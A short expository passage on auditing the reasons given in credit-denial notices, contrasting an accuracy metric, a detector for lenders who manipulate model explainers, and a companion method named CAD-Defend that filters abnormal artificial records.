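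An auditor checking the reasons on credit-denial notices needs a metric, because each applicant is entitled to accurate reasons whether or not the lender meant to deceive. An investigator who suspects bad faith needs a detector, but a flag from the detector doesn't show which feature the lender is hiding. To find that feature, she can use a companion method, CAD-Defend, which discards artificial records with abnormal outputs and generates new ones until the explainer has enough. It makes sense to run the detector first, since a flag is also a good reason not to trust any metric that relies on the model's outputs on artificial records.
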